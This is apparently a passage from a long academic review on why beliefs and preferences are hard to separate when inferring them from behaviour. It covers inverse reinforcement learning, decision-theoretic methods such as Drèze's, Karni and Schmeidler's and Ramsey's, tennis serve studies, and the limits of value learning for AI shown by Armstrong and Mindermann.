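|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
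| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

These are large improvements, but the evidence on preferences is weaker than the demonstration with the light suggests. Across 100 different settings of that task, the researchers' method estimated the perceptual noise fairly accurately, while the comparison method failed completely. The two methods' estimates of the liking for light were comparable. An agent that plans for its own uncertainty already goes to the light, so adding a liking for light hardly changes its path, and the data therefore contain little information about c.

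All these agents were simulated and knew how noisy their own perception was, but people may not know this about themselves. Someone with poor eyesight who thinks it is good would not visit the light but would miss the target by a wide margin. A model with a single σ for both actual and believed noise could not describe this person correctly. It would need a second parameter, and Straub and colleagues warn that adding parameters makes ambiguous solutions more likely.

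### Learning only what the expert prefers

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, avoid the problem by defining preferences differently. They train a neural network to predict an expert's next observation from the current one, and treat the predicted distribution as the preference distribution, C. A new agent then tries to bring about what the expert would have seen next. It learns its own model of how the environment works and does not use the expert's beliefs.

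Preferences learned this way can include intermediate steps. In one test task, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back away from the goal to gain momentum. A preference for being at the goal gives the agent no reason to back away, but a preference for the expert's next position does. The researchers trained the network on 5,000 pairs of observations and report that the learned preferences were more efficient than ones fixed in advance. Their method did better than an established IRL algorithm on two tasks, but direct imitation of the expert did about as well as their method on one of these tasks and better on the other.

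Shin and colleagues state that their approach stops inverse reinforcement learning from being ill-posed. It does this by assuming that whatever happens to an expert is what the expert wanted. This assumption is reasonable for a skilled expert in a simple game. But if drivers follow the car ahead closely because they wrongly expect the gap to widen, their next observation is another short gap, and the method will infer that they prefer short gaps.

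### What the accuracy prior does to a mistaken agent

The accuracy prior can lead to the same mistake, even though it treats beliefs and preferences as separate. Fred, the commuter from the previous section, believes that leaving later gets him to work on time 65% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Leaving early gets him there on time 90% of the time. Arriving on time adds 8 to his utility and leaving early subtracts 0.8. He leaves early on 73% of days.

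Suppose a researcher with a long record of his journeys knows everything except Fred's belief q about leaving later and the value v he places on punctuality. With δ = 0.9 and a choice noise of 1, his choices fit perfectly whenever

(0.9 − q) v = 2

A belief of 65% with a value of 8 explains Fred's choices as well as a belief of 40% with a value of 4. Only the accuracy prior distinguishes the two pairs, and it is highest at the true 40%. The researcher therefore makes the same error as under rational expectations and infers half the value that Fred places on punctuality. A weight λ of 0.001 gives the same answer as a weight of 1,000, because the two pairs fit the choices equally well.

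If the researcher also allows for Fred preferring the later train, the error can appear in that preference instead. According to the formula for Δr, correcting his belief from 65% to 40% while leaving v at 8 requires an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.25 × 8 = 1.8 for leaving later, although Fred has no such preference. Both descriptions predict that he would still leave early on 73% of days if told the true figure, but he would actually leave early on 94%.

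If the researcher instead knows from another source that punctuality is worth 8 to Fred, Fred's choices provide evidence about his belief. The value of λ then determines how far the prior overrides that evidence.

| λ | Estimated belief about leaving later | Predicted share of days on which he leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 74% |
| 1 | 62% | 77% |
| 4 | 57% | 83% |
| 100 | 41% | 94% |

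With a high λ, the model no longer fits, since Fred leaves early on only 73% of days. The researcher could tell from the poor fit that the assumption of accurate beliefs is wrong. When the value of punctuality is a free parameter, the model fits despite this wrong assumption, because an error in the inferred preference exactly compensates for the error about Fred's beliefs.

Collecting more data does not help in either case. An ordinary prior loses influence as the record grows, but the accuracy prior contains a term for every recorded transition, so its influence grows at the same rate as the evidence from the choices. With λ = 4, the estimate stays at 57% however long the researcher observes Fred.

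The same error could affect the estimated preferred headway of 18 meters. Suppose drivers want 24 meters but always expect the car ahead to pull away by another 6. They would be content at 18 meters, and the gap would stay there. If the fit rewards accurate prediction, the fitted model would predict that the gap stays at 18 meters, and the estimated preference would be 18 meters instead of 24.

Experienced drivers are unlikely to make such an error for long, because they see within seconds whether the gap has widened. This makes the accuracy prior easier to defend for car following than for many other kinds of behavior. Fred, by contrast, learns how reliable the later departure is only on the 27% of days when he takes it, and a commuter who always leaves early never finds out. Wei and colleagues leave the search for suitable priors for people with biased beliefs to future work.

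## Evidence that can separate beliefs from preferences

A prior can favor one of two explanations that fit the behavior equally well, but it adds no information about the person. To find out which explanation is true, a researcher has to know the person's beliefs or preferences from another source, or collect observations for which the two explanations predict different behavior.

### Assuming the preferences

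If a researcher knows what people want, their choices are evidence of what they believe. Competitive sport suits this approach because players are presumably trying to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies whether leading professionals aim their serves to the receiver's left, to the right, or at the body, using data from the Match Charting Project, a crowdsourced record of professional matches.

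For each pairing of server and receiver, the researchers estimated how often a serve in each direction lands in, and how often the server then wins the point. The estimates account for the side of the court, whether the serve is a first or second serve, and whether it repeats the direction of the last first serve to that side. They then assumed that the server wants only to win the game, and searched for the beliefs about these probabilities that best explain the recorded serves.

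A tennis player who varies the direction of serves to stay unpredictable should find every direction equally good. Otherwise, the player could win more by using the better directions more often. One study of ten pairings among six former world number ones found that in most pairings the directions were not equally good. It estimates that Nadal could have won 92% of his service games against Djokovic, instead of 71%, by always choosing the best direction, if Djokovic had not adapted. It concludes that the main cause is players' false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses.

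However, the inferred beliefs depend on the exact goal the researchers assume. They tried three goals: winning the whole game, winning the current point, and winning on the current serve, ignoring the second serve. The table shows the share of games a server would expect to win under two of these goals, given the inferred beliefs.

| Server and receiver | Games the server actually won | Expected, if the goal is to win each point | Expected, if the goal is to win the game |
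|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% |

If Nadal plans for the whole game, he must be very pessimistic about serving to Federer, but if he thinks only about the current point, his overall expectations look accurate. The point model fitted best in four of the ten pairings, the serve model in three and the game model in one. In the other two, a flexible description of the serves fitted better than all three. But the measure of fit covers the outcomes of the serves as well as their directions, so it favors beliefs that are close to the truth, as the accuracy prior does. The evidence about what servers want therefore depends partly on an assumption about what they believe.

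Researchers also dispute whether the players hold false beliefs at all. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analyzed nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to what theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues think their own result differs largely because they accounted for the direction of earlier serves. Their test rejects equal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten pairings when it accounts for this, but in only two when it does not. Yet in eight of the ten, they found no significant evidence that the direction of earlier serves affects the outcome.

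A reviewer also objected that players may know things missing from the data, such as how tired they are. The researchers reply that a strategy that ignores such information would still win more games on average. This supports their claim that the players could do better, but a player with private information could hold beliefs that differ from the long-run averages without being wrong.

The assumption that players want only to win may be false too. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same database to study how much risk servers take. A safer serve is more likely to land in but easier to return. Dupuy assumes that players choose perfectly, so a player who does not choose the serves that win the most points must want something else as well. In the model, a player can value winning a point in a rally more or less than winning it with the serve alone. Dupuy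 estimates that 119 of 151 players (79%) prefer to win in rallies, and the preference is statistically significant for 76 of them. Dupuy calculates that giving up this preference would raise a player's expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000.

A false belief and a preference for rallies can lead a tennis player to choose the same serves. Suppose a safe second serve lands in 90% of the time and wins 55% of the points when it does, so it wins 49.5% of points overall. A risky one lands in 80% of the time and wins 65% of those points, or 52% overall. A player who always chooses the safe serve may wrongly believe that the risky one lands in only 75% of the time, and so expect it to win only 48.75% of points. Or the player may know the true figures and enjoy rallies. If unreturned serves account for 9 of the 49.5 percentage points with the safe serve and 20 of the 52 with the risky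 one, a player who values winning a rally 30% more than winning on an unreturned serve will prefer the safe serve.

Dupuy supports the second interpretation with players' statements about enjoying the game and with how top players train. They spend about 90% of their training time on rallies, although servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. But players who overestimated how much rallies matter for winning would train the same way.

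### Teaching the beliefs

Researchers can instead try to make sure that participants have accurate beliefs by explaining the task, testing their understanding, and letting them practice. They then take the true probabilities as the participants' beliefs, so that choices reveal preferences, apart from any remaining ambiguity between preferences and precision. The test should ask about the same quantities that the model fixes, but the questionnaire in the Tulsa studies did not ask people what they thought the odds were.

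Enough practice can correct a false belief. Suppose the maze subject with log preferences of ±4 believes that the correct arm gives a reward 70% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, and this belief carries as much weight as ten observed outcomes.

| Outcomes seen in the correct arm | Believed payout | Estimated log preferences if the researcher assumes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | ±2.0 |
| 20 | 83% | ±3.3 |
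| 100 | 88% | ±3.8 |

Participants learn about an option only if they try it, so the practice trials should require them to try every option. Practice helps less if participants think the odds may change, because they then have reason to disregard older outcomes.

People who accept a stated probability may still act as if it were different. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. If a participant treats a 1% chance of a prize like a 5% chance, a researcher who assumes 1% will overestimate the participant's desire for the prize by a factor of five.

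Training also removes the beliefs that a researcher may want to study. After enough practice, an unusually pessimistic patient may have accurate beliefs about the maze. The researcher can then estimate how much the patient wants the reward, but not what the patient expects outside the laboratory.

### Changing the environment

Dora and Emil, the commuters who have the same beliefs and different rewards, both leave early on 73% of days. When a new timetable raises the later departure's chance of getting them to work on time from 40% to 80%, Dora leaves early on 39% of days, while Emil still does so on 73%. A researcher who sees Dora's behavior under both timetables has two equations for two unknowns, the reward e for leaving early and the value v of arriving on time:

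e + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.4) × v = 1

e + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.8) × v = −0.44

The only solution is v = 4 and e = −0.8, which are Dora's true values. For Emil, the right-hand side is 1 in both equations, so v = 0 and e = 1.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In each environment, the reward depends on the observed policy and on one unknown value per state. If the reward is the same in both environments, then for every state and action

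σ ln π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − δ Σ_s' p₁(s' | s, a) V₁(s') = σ ln π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − δ Σ_s' p₂(s' | s, a) V₂(s')

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the environments. With at least two actions in each state, there are at least as many equations as unknown values. If the transition probabilities p₁ and p₂ are different enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. The environments must differ in a way that matters for the choice. If both departures became five percentage points more reliable, Dora's behavior would not change, and the researcher would learn nothing.

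The theorem requires the researcher to know what the agent believes in both environments. Fred, who values punctuality at 8, believes that leaving later gets him to work on time 65% of the time under the old timetable, although the true figure is 40%. After reading the new timetable, he correctly believes the figure is 80%, so he now leaves early on 48% of days, with log odds of −0.08. A researcher who assumes Fred's beliefs were accurate both times will calculate v = 3 and e = −0.35, when the true values are 8 and −0.8. The model fits Fred's behavior perfectly under both timetables with these wrong values, so the researcher can't detect the error from the fit.

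With a third timetable, the researcher could detect Fred's false belief about the old one. Suppose the later departure now gets people to work on time 60% of the time, and Fred knows this. The researcher's estimates predict that he will leave early on 61% of days, but he does so on 80%. The researcher could then calculate Fred's true rewards using only the two new timetables, which Fred has read. Given those rewards and Fred's behavior under the old timetable, the researcher could infer that he believed the later departure would get him to work on time 65% of the time. Two environments in which an agent's beliefs are known are therefore enough to infer a false belief in a third.

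Observing the agent in more environments does not generally help if the researcher doesn't know its beliefs in any of them. With three states and two actions, for example, each new environment adds three observed numbers but up to twelve unknown beliefs.

The agent's rewards must also stay the same, and sometimes they don't. If the later train becomes more reliable and draws passengers away from the early one, the early train becomes even quieter, and Emil's reward for taking it rises. Rawat and Rust call the ability to run such experiments a luxury. They also cite work showing that researchers can identify both rewards and discount factors by observing experts with different planning horizons.

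### Letting actions or information change the probabilities

If the value of a prize can vary with the state, a researcher can still multiply each state's probability by some number m(s), divide the utilities in that state by m(s), and predict the same choices. Drèze shows how to rule out these substitutions if the person can influence which state occurs or receives information about it before choosing.

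His example is a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. There are three possible states: no storm, a storm that does minor damage, and a storm that breaks the mast. The sailor can sail alone or take a volunteer crew, which lowers the risk of losing the mast. The sailor can also wait for tomorrow's forecast, which will report whether the storm is heading north across his route or west away from it.

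Suppose the sailor believes the figures in the rows labeled "true" after a forecast of "north". A researcher considers a rival description that halves the probability of minor damage and multiplies the probability of losing the mast by 1.75. It also doubles the utility of money after minor damage and divides the utility of money after the loss of the mast by 1.75.

| | Minor damage | Loss of the mast | Total |
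|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, true | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Alone, rival | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| With a crew, true | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| With a crew, rival | 40% | 35% | 75% |

If the sailor could only leave alone, the rival description would be as good as the true one. With a crew, however, its probabilities add up to only 75%, so the researcher can reject it. In general, a rival has to satisfy

Σ_s p(s | a) m(s) = 1

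for every action a. If the actions provide as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, the only solution is m(s) = 1 everywhere, which leaves the true description.

Information can provide more equations of the same kind. Suppose a forecast of "west" means there will be no storm. Then m must equal 1 in that state, and the choice of whether to take a crew settles the other two. This works only if the researcher knows how likely the sailor thinks each forecast is, for example because the weather office publishes its record. The researcher in the umbrella example didn't know this, so the forecast there could not separate beliefs from preferences.

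The method also assumes that the value of money does not depend on the action. If a dollar is worth only three quarters as much to the sailor when he has a crew, perhaps because he would share it, then the rival description fits his choices again. Its probabilities with a crew become 53% and 47%, and the lower value of money makes up the difference. Drèze writes that he found no way to relax this assumption without losing the result. He also concedes that most situations probably do not offer enough variation in probabilities to determine everything.

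An agent's influence over events can also make its beliefs harder to infer. Baccelli describes a researcher who wants to know an archer's beliefs about hitting a target. If the archer is offered a bet that pays $100 for missing, he may accept it and miss on purpose. The researcher therefore has to model what the archer will do after accepting each bet.

Mr. Smith cannot affect his wife's operation, so only information, such as a medical test whose results have known frequencies, can help separate his beliefs from his preferences. Baccelli argues that nobody can fully identify a person's beliefs from choices alone if that person cannot influence the outcome. Using a medical test is consistent with this argument, because the known frequencies are evidence about beliefs that does not come from choices.

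### Stipulating the probabilities

Researchers can also ask people what they would prefer if the probabilities were given. Baccelli explains a theorem by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that uses this method. The researcher first observes ordinary bets, which reveal the product of probability and utility in each state, and then asks for preferences between lotteries over combinations such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery specifies how likely the operation is to succeed, so the person's own opinion about that should play no part.

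Suppose Mr. Smith believes that his wife has an even chance of surviving and would enjoy money half as much after her death. In ordinary bets, he values a dollar paid if she lives twice as much as a dollar paid if she dies. A researcher then asks him to assume that her chance is exactly 50%, and his valuations stay the same. The whole difference must therefore come from utility, so Mr. Smith considers both outcomes equally likely. If the difference had disappeared under this assumption, it would have come from his beliefs, and his probability of her survival would have been two thirds.

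With Karl Vind, Karni and Schmeidler also studied a version with a single stipulated set of probabilities. Baccelli points out that this does not identify beliefs uniquely. Like the single action in the sailor's case, a single stipulation gives only one equation. The person also has to compare lotteries that assign different probabilities to the operation's outcomes, such as "$100 and she has survived" for certain and "$0 and she has died" for certain. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem, in which an imaginary auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state.

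These theorems allow utility to differ between states, and they work even for a husband who would become cautious or reject money after his wife's death. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the method can at least show that his indifference comes from his preferences and not from certainty that she will live.

However, nobody can observe such preferences in real choices. Mr. Smith can never choose whether his wife survives, so the researcher has to rely on what he says he would prefer. His answers are also misleading if he cannot set his own opinion aside. If he is told to assume a 50% chance that she survives but still thinks she will probably die, the researcher will mistake part of his belief for a preference.

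### Starting from a neutral event

Ramsey's method first measures utilities, using an event that the person does not care about, and then uses those utilities to measure beliefs. Suppose a person does not care how a coin lands and prefers a weekend trip to nothing. The researcher offers a choice between a bet that gives the trip on heads and nothing on tails, and a bet that does the reverse. If the person is indifferent, they assign heads a probability of one half.

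The researcher can now build a utility scale on which getting nothing is 0 and the trip is 1. If the person is indifferent between a dinner and a bet that gives the trip on heads and nothing on tails, the dinner has a utility of 0.5. If the person is indifferent between a theater ticket and a bet that gives the trip on heads and the dinner on tails, the ticket has a utility of 0.75.

Finally, the researcher offers the trip if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If the person is indifferent between this bet and the theater ticket, the probability of rain is 0.75. More generally, if the person is indifferent between a prize y and a bet that pays x if the event happens and z otherwise, then

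p = [u(y) − u(z)] / [u(x) − u(z)]

The researcher does not need to know the coin's probability of heads, because the person's choices show that they consider heads and tails equally likely. But the last step assumes that the trip is worth as much in the rain as it was in the coin bets. If rain lowers the trip's utility from 1 to 0.8, a person who believes the chance of rain is 75% will value the bet at 0.6, and the researcher will wrongly infer that they believe it is 60%.

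The researcher could try to measure the value of a rainy trip separately, but this would require offering "a trip in the rain if heads", and the coin toss doesn't affect the weather. Baccelli argues that methods based on Ramsey's idea cannot avoid this difficulty. A prize that can occur in both states may differ in value between them, and if each prize can occur in only one state, the theory has no way to express the problem.

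### Asking people what they believe

The most direct method is to ask the agent what it believes. If Fred says how often he expects to be on time when he leaves later, the researcher can use his answer to calculate how much he values punctuality. But small errors in his answer affect the estimate. If Fred believes 65% but rounds to 60%, the estimated value is 6.7 instead of 8, and if he rounds to 70%, it is 10.

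Researchers often pay for accuracy to encourage careful answers. A common payment rule, the quadratic score, pays a person who reports the probability r

1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens, and 1 − r² if it doesn't

multiplied by some sum of money. A person who believes the probability is p and wants as much money as possible on average does best by reporting r = p. But if a dollar is worth more in one state than in the other, the best report is distorted in the same way as the probability in Anscombe and Aumann's method.

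The effect can be large. Suppose a farmer earns $40,000 in a drought year and $80,000 otherwise, and the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her income, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her in a drought. If she believes the chance of drought is 25%, her best report is 0.25 × 2 / (0.25 × 2 + 0.75) = 40%. She exaggerates the risk because the payment also insures her against drought.

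Baccelli gives a more extreme case, in which an expert is asked to predict an election in her country. She thinks a certain candidate will win, but considers this such a disaster that no payment would matter to her afterwards. She would bet as if the candidate could not win, like the Mr. Smith to whom nothing matters after his wife's death. Under the quadratic score, her best report of the probability of a win would also be zero.

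Karni proposed a different payment rule in 2009, which works even if people dislike risk. The person reports a probability for an event, and the researcher draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the report is at least as high as the number, the person receives a bet that pays a prize if the event happens. Otherwise, the person receives a lottery that pays the same prize with a probability equal to the number. The honest report is best because it gives the person whichever option is more likely to win. But if the prize's value to the person depends on whether the event happens, the best report again differs from the person's true belief.

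A researcher can avoid these distortions by asking people what they believe and paying them nothing, or a fixed amount whatever they answer. People then have less reason to think carefully, and some may have other reasons to misstate their beliefs. Economists also prefer bets because they want to know which beliefs a person is prepared to act on. Without bets, the researcher can partly check whether people act on their reported beliefs by testing whether those beliefs predict their choices in a new situation.

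### Information-seeking, response times and brain signals

Choices about information can separate some explanations that ordinary choices cannot. Fred and Dora behave alike under the old timetable because his higher estimate of the later departure (65% against her 40%) offsets his stronger wish to be punctual. Suppose an app can tell them in the evening whether leaving later the next day would get them there on time. If it would, they can save themselves the early start, and otherwise they leave early. If both always choose the better option, the app is worth

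(chance that leaving later works) × (gain from leaving later when it works)

This is 0.65 × 1.52 = 0.99 for Fred and 0.4 × 1.16 = 0.46 for Dora. If checking the app costs 0.7, Fred checks it and Dora doesn't. But people may also look things up out of curiosity. If the value of punctuality can vary with the state, the substitution of probabilities and utilities also applies to the decision to check, because checking and then choosing is itself an act with a prize in each state.

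Eye movements provide similar evidence, since people tend to look where they expect to learn something, as participants did in the picture task of Mirza and colleagues. Response times mostly provide information about how much the options differ in value, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. A large difference could result from either a belief or a preference. In the simulated Stroop task of Parr and colleagues, response times helped to estimate a preference and a habit, but neither parameter was a belief about how the task works.

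A person's reaction to an outcome may be more helpful, because it depends on what the person expected. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Suppose a signal in Fred's brain measured the difference between the actual and expected reward exactly. When he leaves later, he expects a value of 0.65 × 8 = 5.2, so the signal would be +2.8 if he arrived on time and −5.2 if he arrived late. For Dora, the signals would be +2.4 and −1.6. The size of the positive signal divided by the size of the negative one is (1 − q)/q, which depends only on q, the believed probability of arriving on time, and not on the value of punctuality. This ratio would be 0.54 for Fred and 1.5 for Dora.

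Real recordings are less exact. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can't drop much further to signal a large disappointment, and brain scans measure their activity only indirectly. If disappointments registered at half their true strength, Fred's ratio would double to 1.08, and the researcher would infer a belief of 48% instead of 65%. The researcher would first have to calibrate the signal in a task where the person's beliefs are known, for example through instruction and practice.

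### What each method requires

| Method | What it can identify | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the preferences | Beliefs | The person has exactly the goal that the researcher assumes |
| Teach the beliefs | Preferences | The person accepts the true probabilities and uses them at face value |
| Change the environment | Rewards, up to a constant | The researcher knows the person's beliefs in both environments, which differ enough, and the rewards stay the same |
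| Use actions or information that change the probabilities | Beliefs and utilities | The probabilities vary enough, utility does not depend on the action, and the researcher knows how likely the person thinks each piece of information is |
| Stipulate the probabilities | Beliefs and utilities | The person can set aside their own beliefs and report preferences between situations they could never choose |
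| Start from a neutral event | Utilities, then beliefs | Each prize has the same value in every state |
| Ask, with payment for accuracy | Beliefs, then preferences from choices | The payment has the same value in every state |
| Ask, without such payment | Beliefs, then preferences from choices | The person answers carefully and honestly |
| Observe information-seeking | Beliefs and preferences, in suitable tasks | The researcher knows how much the person values information for its own sake, and utility does not depend on the state |
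| Record response times or brain signals | Strength of preference, or what the person expected | The researcher knows how the measurement depends on beliefs and values |

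## The same limit in learning human values from behavior

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from what they do or approve of, and acts on the result. A social network does a simple version of this when it chooses posts based on the user's past clicks. Evans and colleagues warn that a model can predict behavior well and still be wrong about what the person values. Their example is someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit.

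False beliefs can mislead such a system too. Suppose Ivan pays $30 a month for a herbal supplement because he thinks it halves his risk of a heart attack, although it does nothing. A drug that really halves the risk costs the same, but he has never bought it because he thinks the supplement is enough. An AI system learns his preferences from his purchases and assumes that he knows what both products do. It concludes that he likes the supplement for its own sake and would not pay $30 a month to halve his risk. When he can afford only one of the two, the system buys the supplement, and his risk stays twice as high as it would be with the drug.

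### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behavior reveals about a person's goals if the observer knows nothing about how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function r, which gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1, and a planner f, which turns the reward function into behavior. A pair of planner and reward fits the person's policy π if

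f(r) = π

The planner includes all the person's errors, such as forgetting, looking only a few steps ahead, or holding false beliefs. Ivan's planner, for example, works out what would be best if the supplement halved the risk of a heart attack. The belief–preference confound is therefore a special case of a larger problem. In that special case, the observer knows that the person plans sensibly and doesn't know only their beliefs and rewards.

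Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. They prove that every reward function r still fits. Because nothing restricts the planner f, it can produce π whatever reward function it receives, so f(r) = π for any r. Fewer reward functions fit when only the person's beliefs are unknown. If Ivan disliked taking the supplement and did not care about his heart, no belief about heart attacks would explain his purchases.

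The table shows five pairs that fit Ivan's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly, but with a false belief about the supplement | Avoiding a heart attack | Buy the drug |
| Plans sensibly, with accurate beliefs | Taking the supplement | Buy the supplement |
| Indifferent: produces Ivan's behavior whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to him |
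| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ivan does, 0 for anything else | Help him go on exactly as before |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ivan does, 0 for anything else | Stop him from doing whatever he does |

The greedy pair resembles the "trivial estimator" that Rawat and Rust describe, which also assigns people rewards for doing what they do. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both parts reversed, and any pair can be reversed this way without changing the behavior. If −f is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−f)(r) = f(−r), then (−f)(−r) = f(r). The correct description of Ivan therefore has a reversed version, in which he wants a heart attack and always chooses what he thinks is the worst way to get one.

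This ambiguity is more serious than the one from reward shaping, which leaves the best policy in the observed environment unchanged. The observer also cannot remove this ambiguity by watching the person in more environments, because π already covers all of them.

### Acting without knowing the reward

A system that cannot identify the reward might still look for a policy that does reasonably well under any reward. The usual measure is regret, the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy that the system follows. If V_r(ρ) is the value of the system's policy ρ under the reward r, then

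Reg(ρ, r) = max V_r − V_r(ρ)

If every reward function is possible, then so is its negative. The best policy for −r is the worst one for r, so the two regrets add up to a fixed amount:

Reg(ρ, r) + Reg(ρ, −r) = max V_r − min V_r

A policy's regret under a reward function r and its regret under −r add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies under r, so at least one of the two regrets is half of that difference or more. Applying this to the r with the largest difference shows that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, if one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, the wrong choice has a regret of 2. A system that cannot tell which is which can toss a coin, for an average regret of 1, but it cannot guarantee anything better. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general bound in 2017 for systems that receive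 a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to value learning.

The bound applies only to the worst case. A system with good reason to think r is much more likely than −r could do far better on average.

### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Machine learning often deals with such ambiguities by favoring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Under a simplicity prior, an explanation's probability halves with each additional bit in that program.

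No pair that fits can be much simpler than the behavior, because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for the pair into a program for the behavior. Each degenerate pair needs only a program for the behavior and a few more lines, such as an instruction to give 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. Reversing a pair also takes only a few more lines, so simplicity does not reliably distinguish what Ivan wants from its opposite.

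These results are semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages in which a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward, add no more than a constant c to the length. It is a matter of judgment how small c must be for a language to count as "reasonable". Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct description of Ivan, and a simplicity prior based on that language would select it. Even with a modest c, the choice of language can matter, since a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000.

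Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the behavior already contains much of this information, so it matters more whether a reasonable pair needs information that the behavior does not contain.

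Armstrong and Mindermann argue that describing one particular person's view of rationality would take extra information, because people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. This does not show that every acceptable description is complex, since the simplest one might not match any particular person's view. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has found a simple method despite long efforts, which they consider suggestive but not proof.

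If they are right, the prior can be overwhelmingly against the reasonable pair. If that pair needs 100 more bits than a degenerate one, the odds against it are about 10³⁰ to 1, and no behavior could change them, because both pairs predict the same behavior. If they are wrong, the reasonable pair is still only about as simple as the degenerate ones, and which pair the prior favors depends on the choice of language.

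Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain simple even when the measure includes running time, if the planner has access to the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures of them, such as one that describes a person as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

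### Possible ways out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that we cannot infer from observation. They note that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. In Ivan's case, assuming that nobody wants a heart attack would rule out the reversed description, and assuming that nobody takes tasteless pills for pleasure would rule out a liking for the supplement.

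The theorem does not rule out this solution, but it implies that behavior cannot test the assumptions, because a wrong assumption can fit the behavior as well as a right one. The accuracy prior of Wei and colleagues, which favors beliefs that predict what really happens, is a normative assumption in this sense. In Ivan's case, it would favor the wrong explanation.

Many researchers instead allow only certain kinds of error. Evans and colleagues allow false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that a person's decisions all serve the same reward and differ only in how many steps ahead the person plans. It cites an experiment in which a mixture of planning depths explained people's choices better than any single strategy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common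 assumption that a person's policy stays fixed and infers the preferences of someone who is still learning.

If we exclude planners that ignore or reverse the reward, an arbitrary reward no longer fits the behavior. But a restricted class of planners can still contain several explanations or exclude the right one. For example, allowing false beliefs leaves both sensible explanations of Ivan's purchases, while ruling them out leaves only the wrong one.

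Asking Ivan why he buys the supplement would probably settle the matter in practice, but the policy in the theorem covers everything a person does, including what they say. A planner that produces Ivan's purchases regardless of what he wants can produce his answers too. His answer helps only if we assume that he knows his own reasons and is trying to tell the truth, which is another normative assumption.

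The theorem concerns only what follows from behavior, so it does not apply to evidence about what happens inside a person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and stays in the game against an opponent who is betting confidently. She may want to win money and judge her chances by the cards, which suggest that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and judge her chances by his confidence, which suggests that she will lose. She stays in either way, although the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could read her decision procedure could tell whether it calculates her chance of winning from the cards or from his confidence, and whether she stays in when that chance is high or low.

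But the observer would have to know what each part of the procedure represents. In a computer program, a variable named "probability of winning" may not represent that probability. Brains have no such labels, so the observer needs further assumptions to interpret them.

A system could also remain uncertain and choose actions that are acceptable under several rewards. If it considers both sensible explanations of Ivan's purchases and he can afford both products, it can buy both, because the two rewards do not conflict. But if it gives equal probability to a reward and its negative, every action has an expected value of zero, and the system has no basis for choosing between them. Watching Ivan for longer does not reduce this uncertainty, since all the pairs that fit predict the same behavior. How well the system's caution works therefore depends on the probabilities it starts with.

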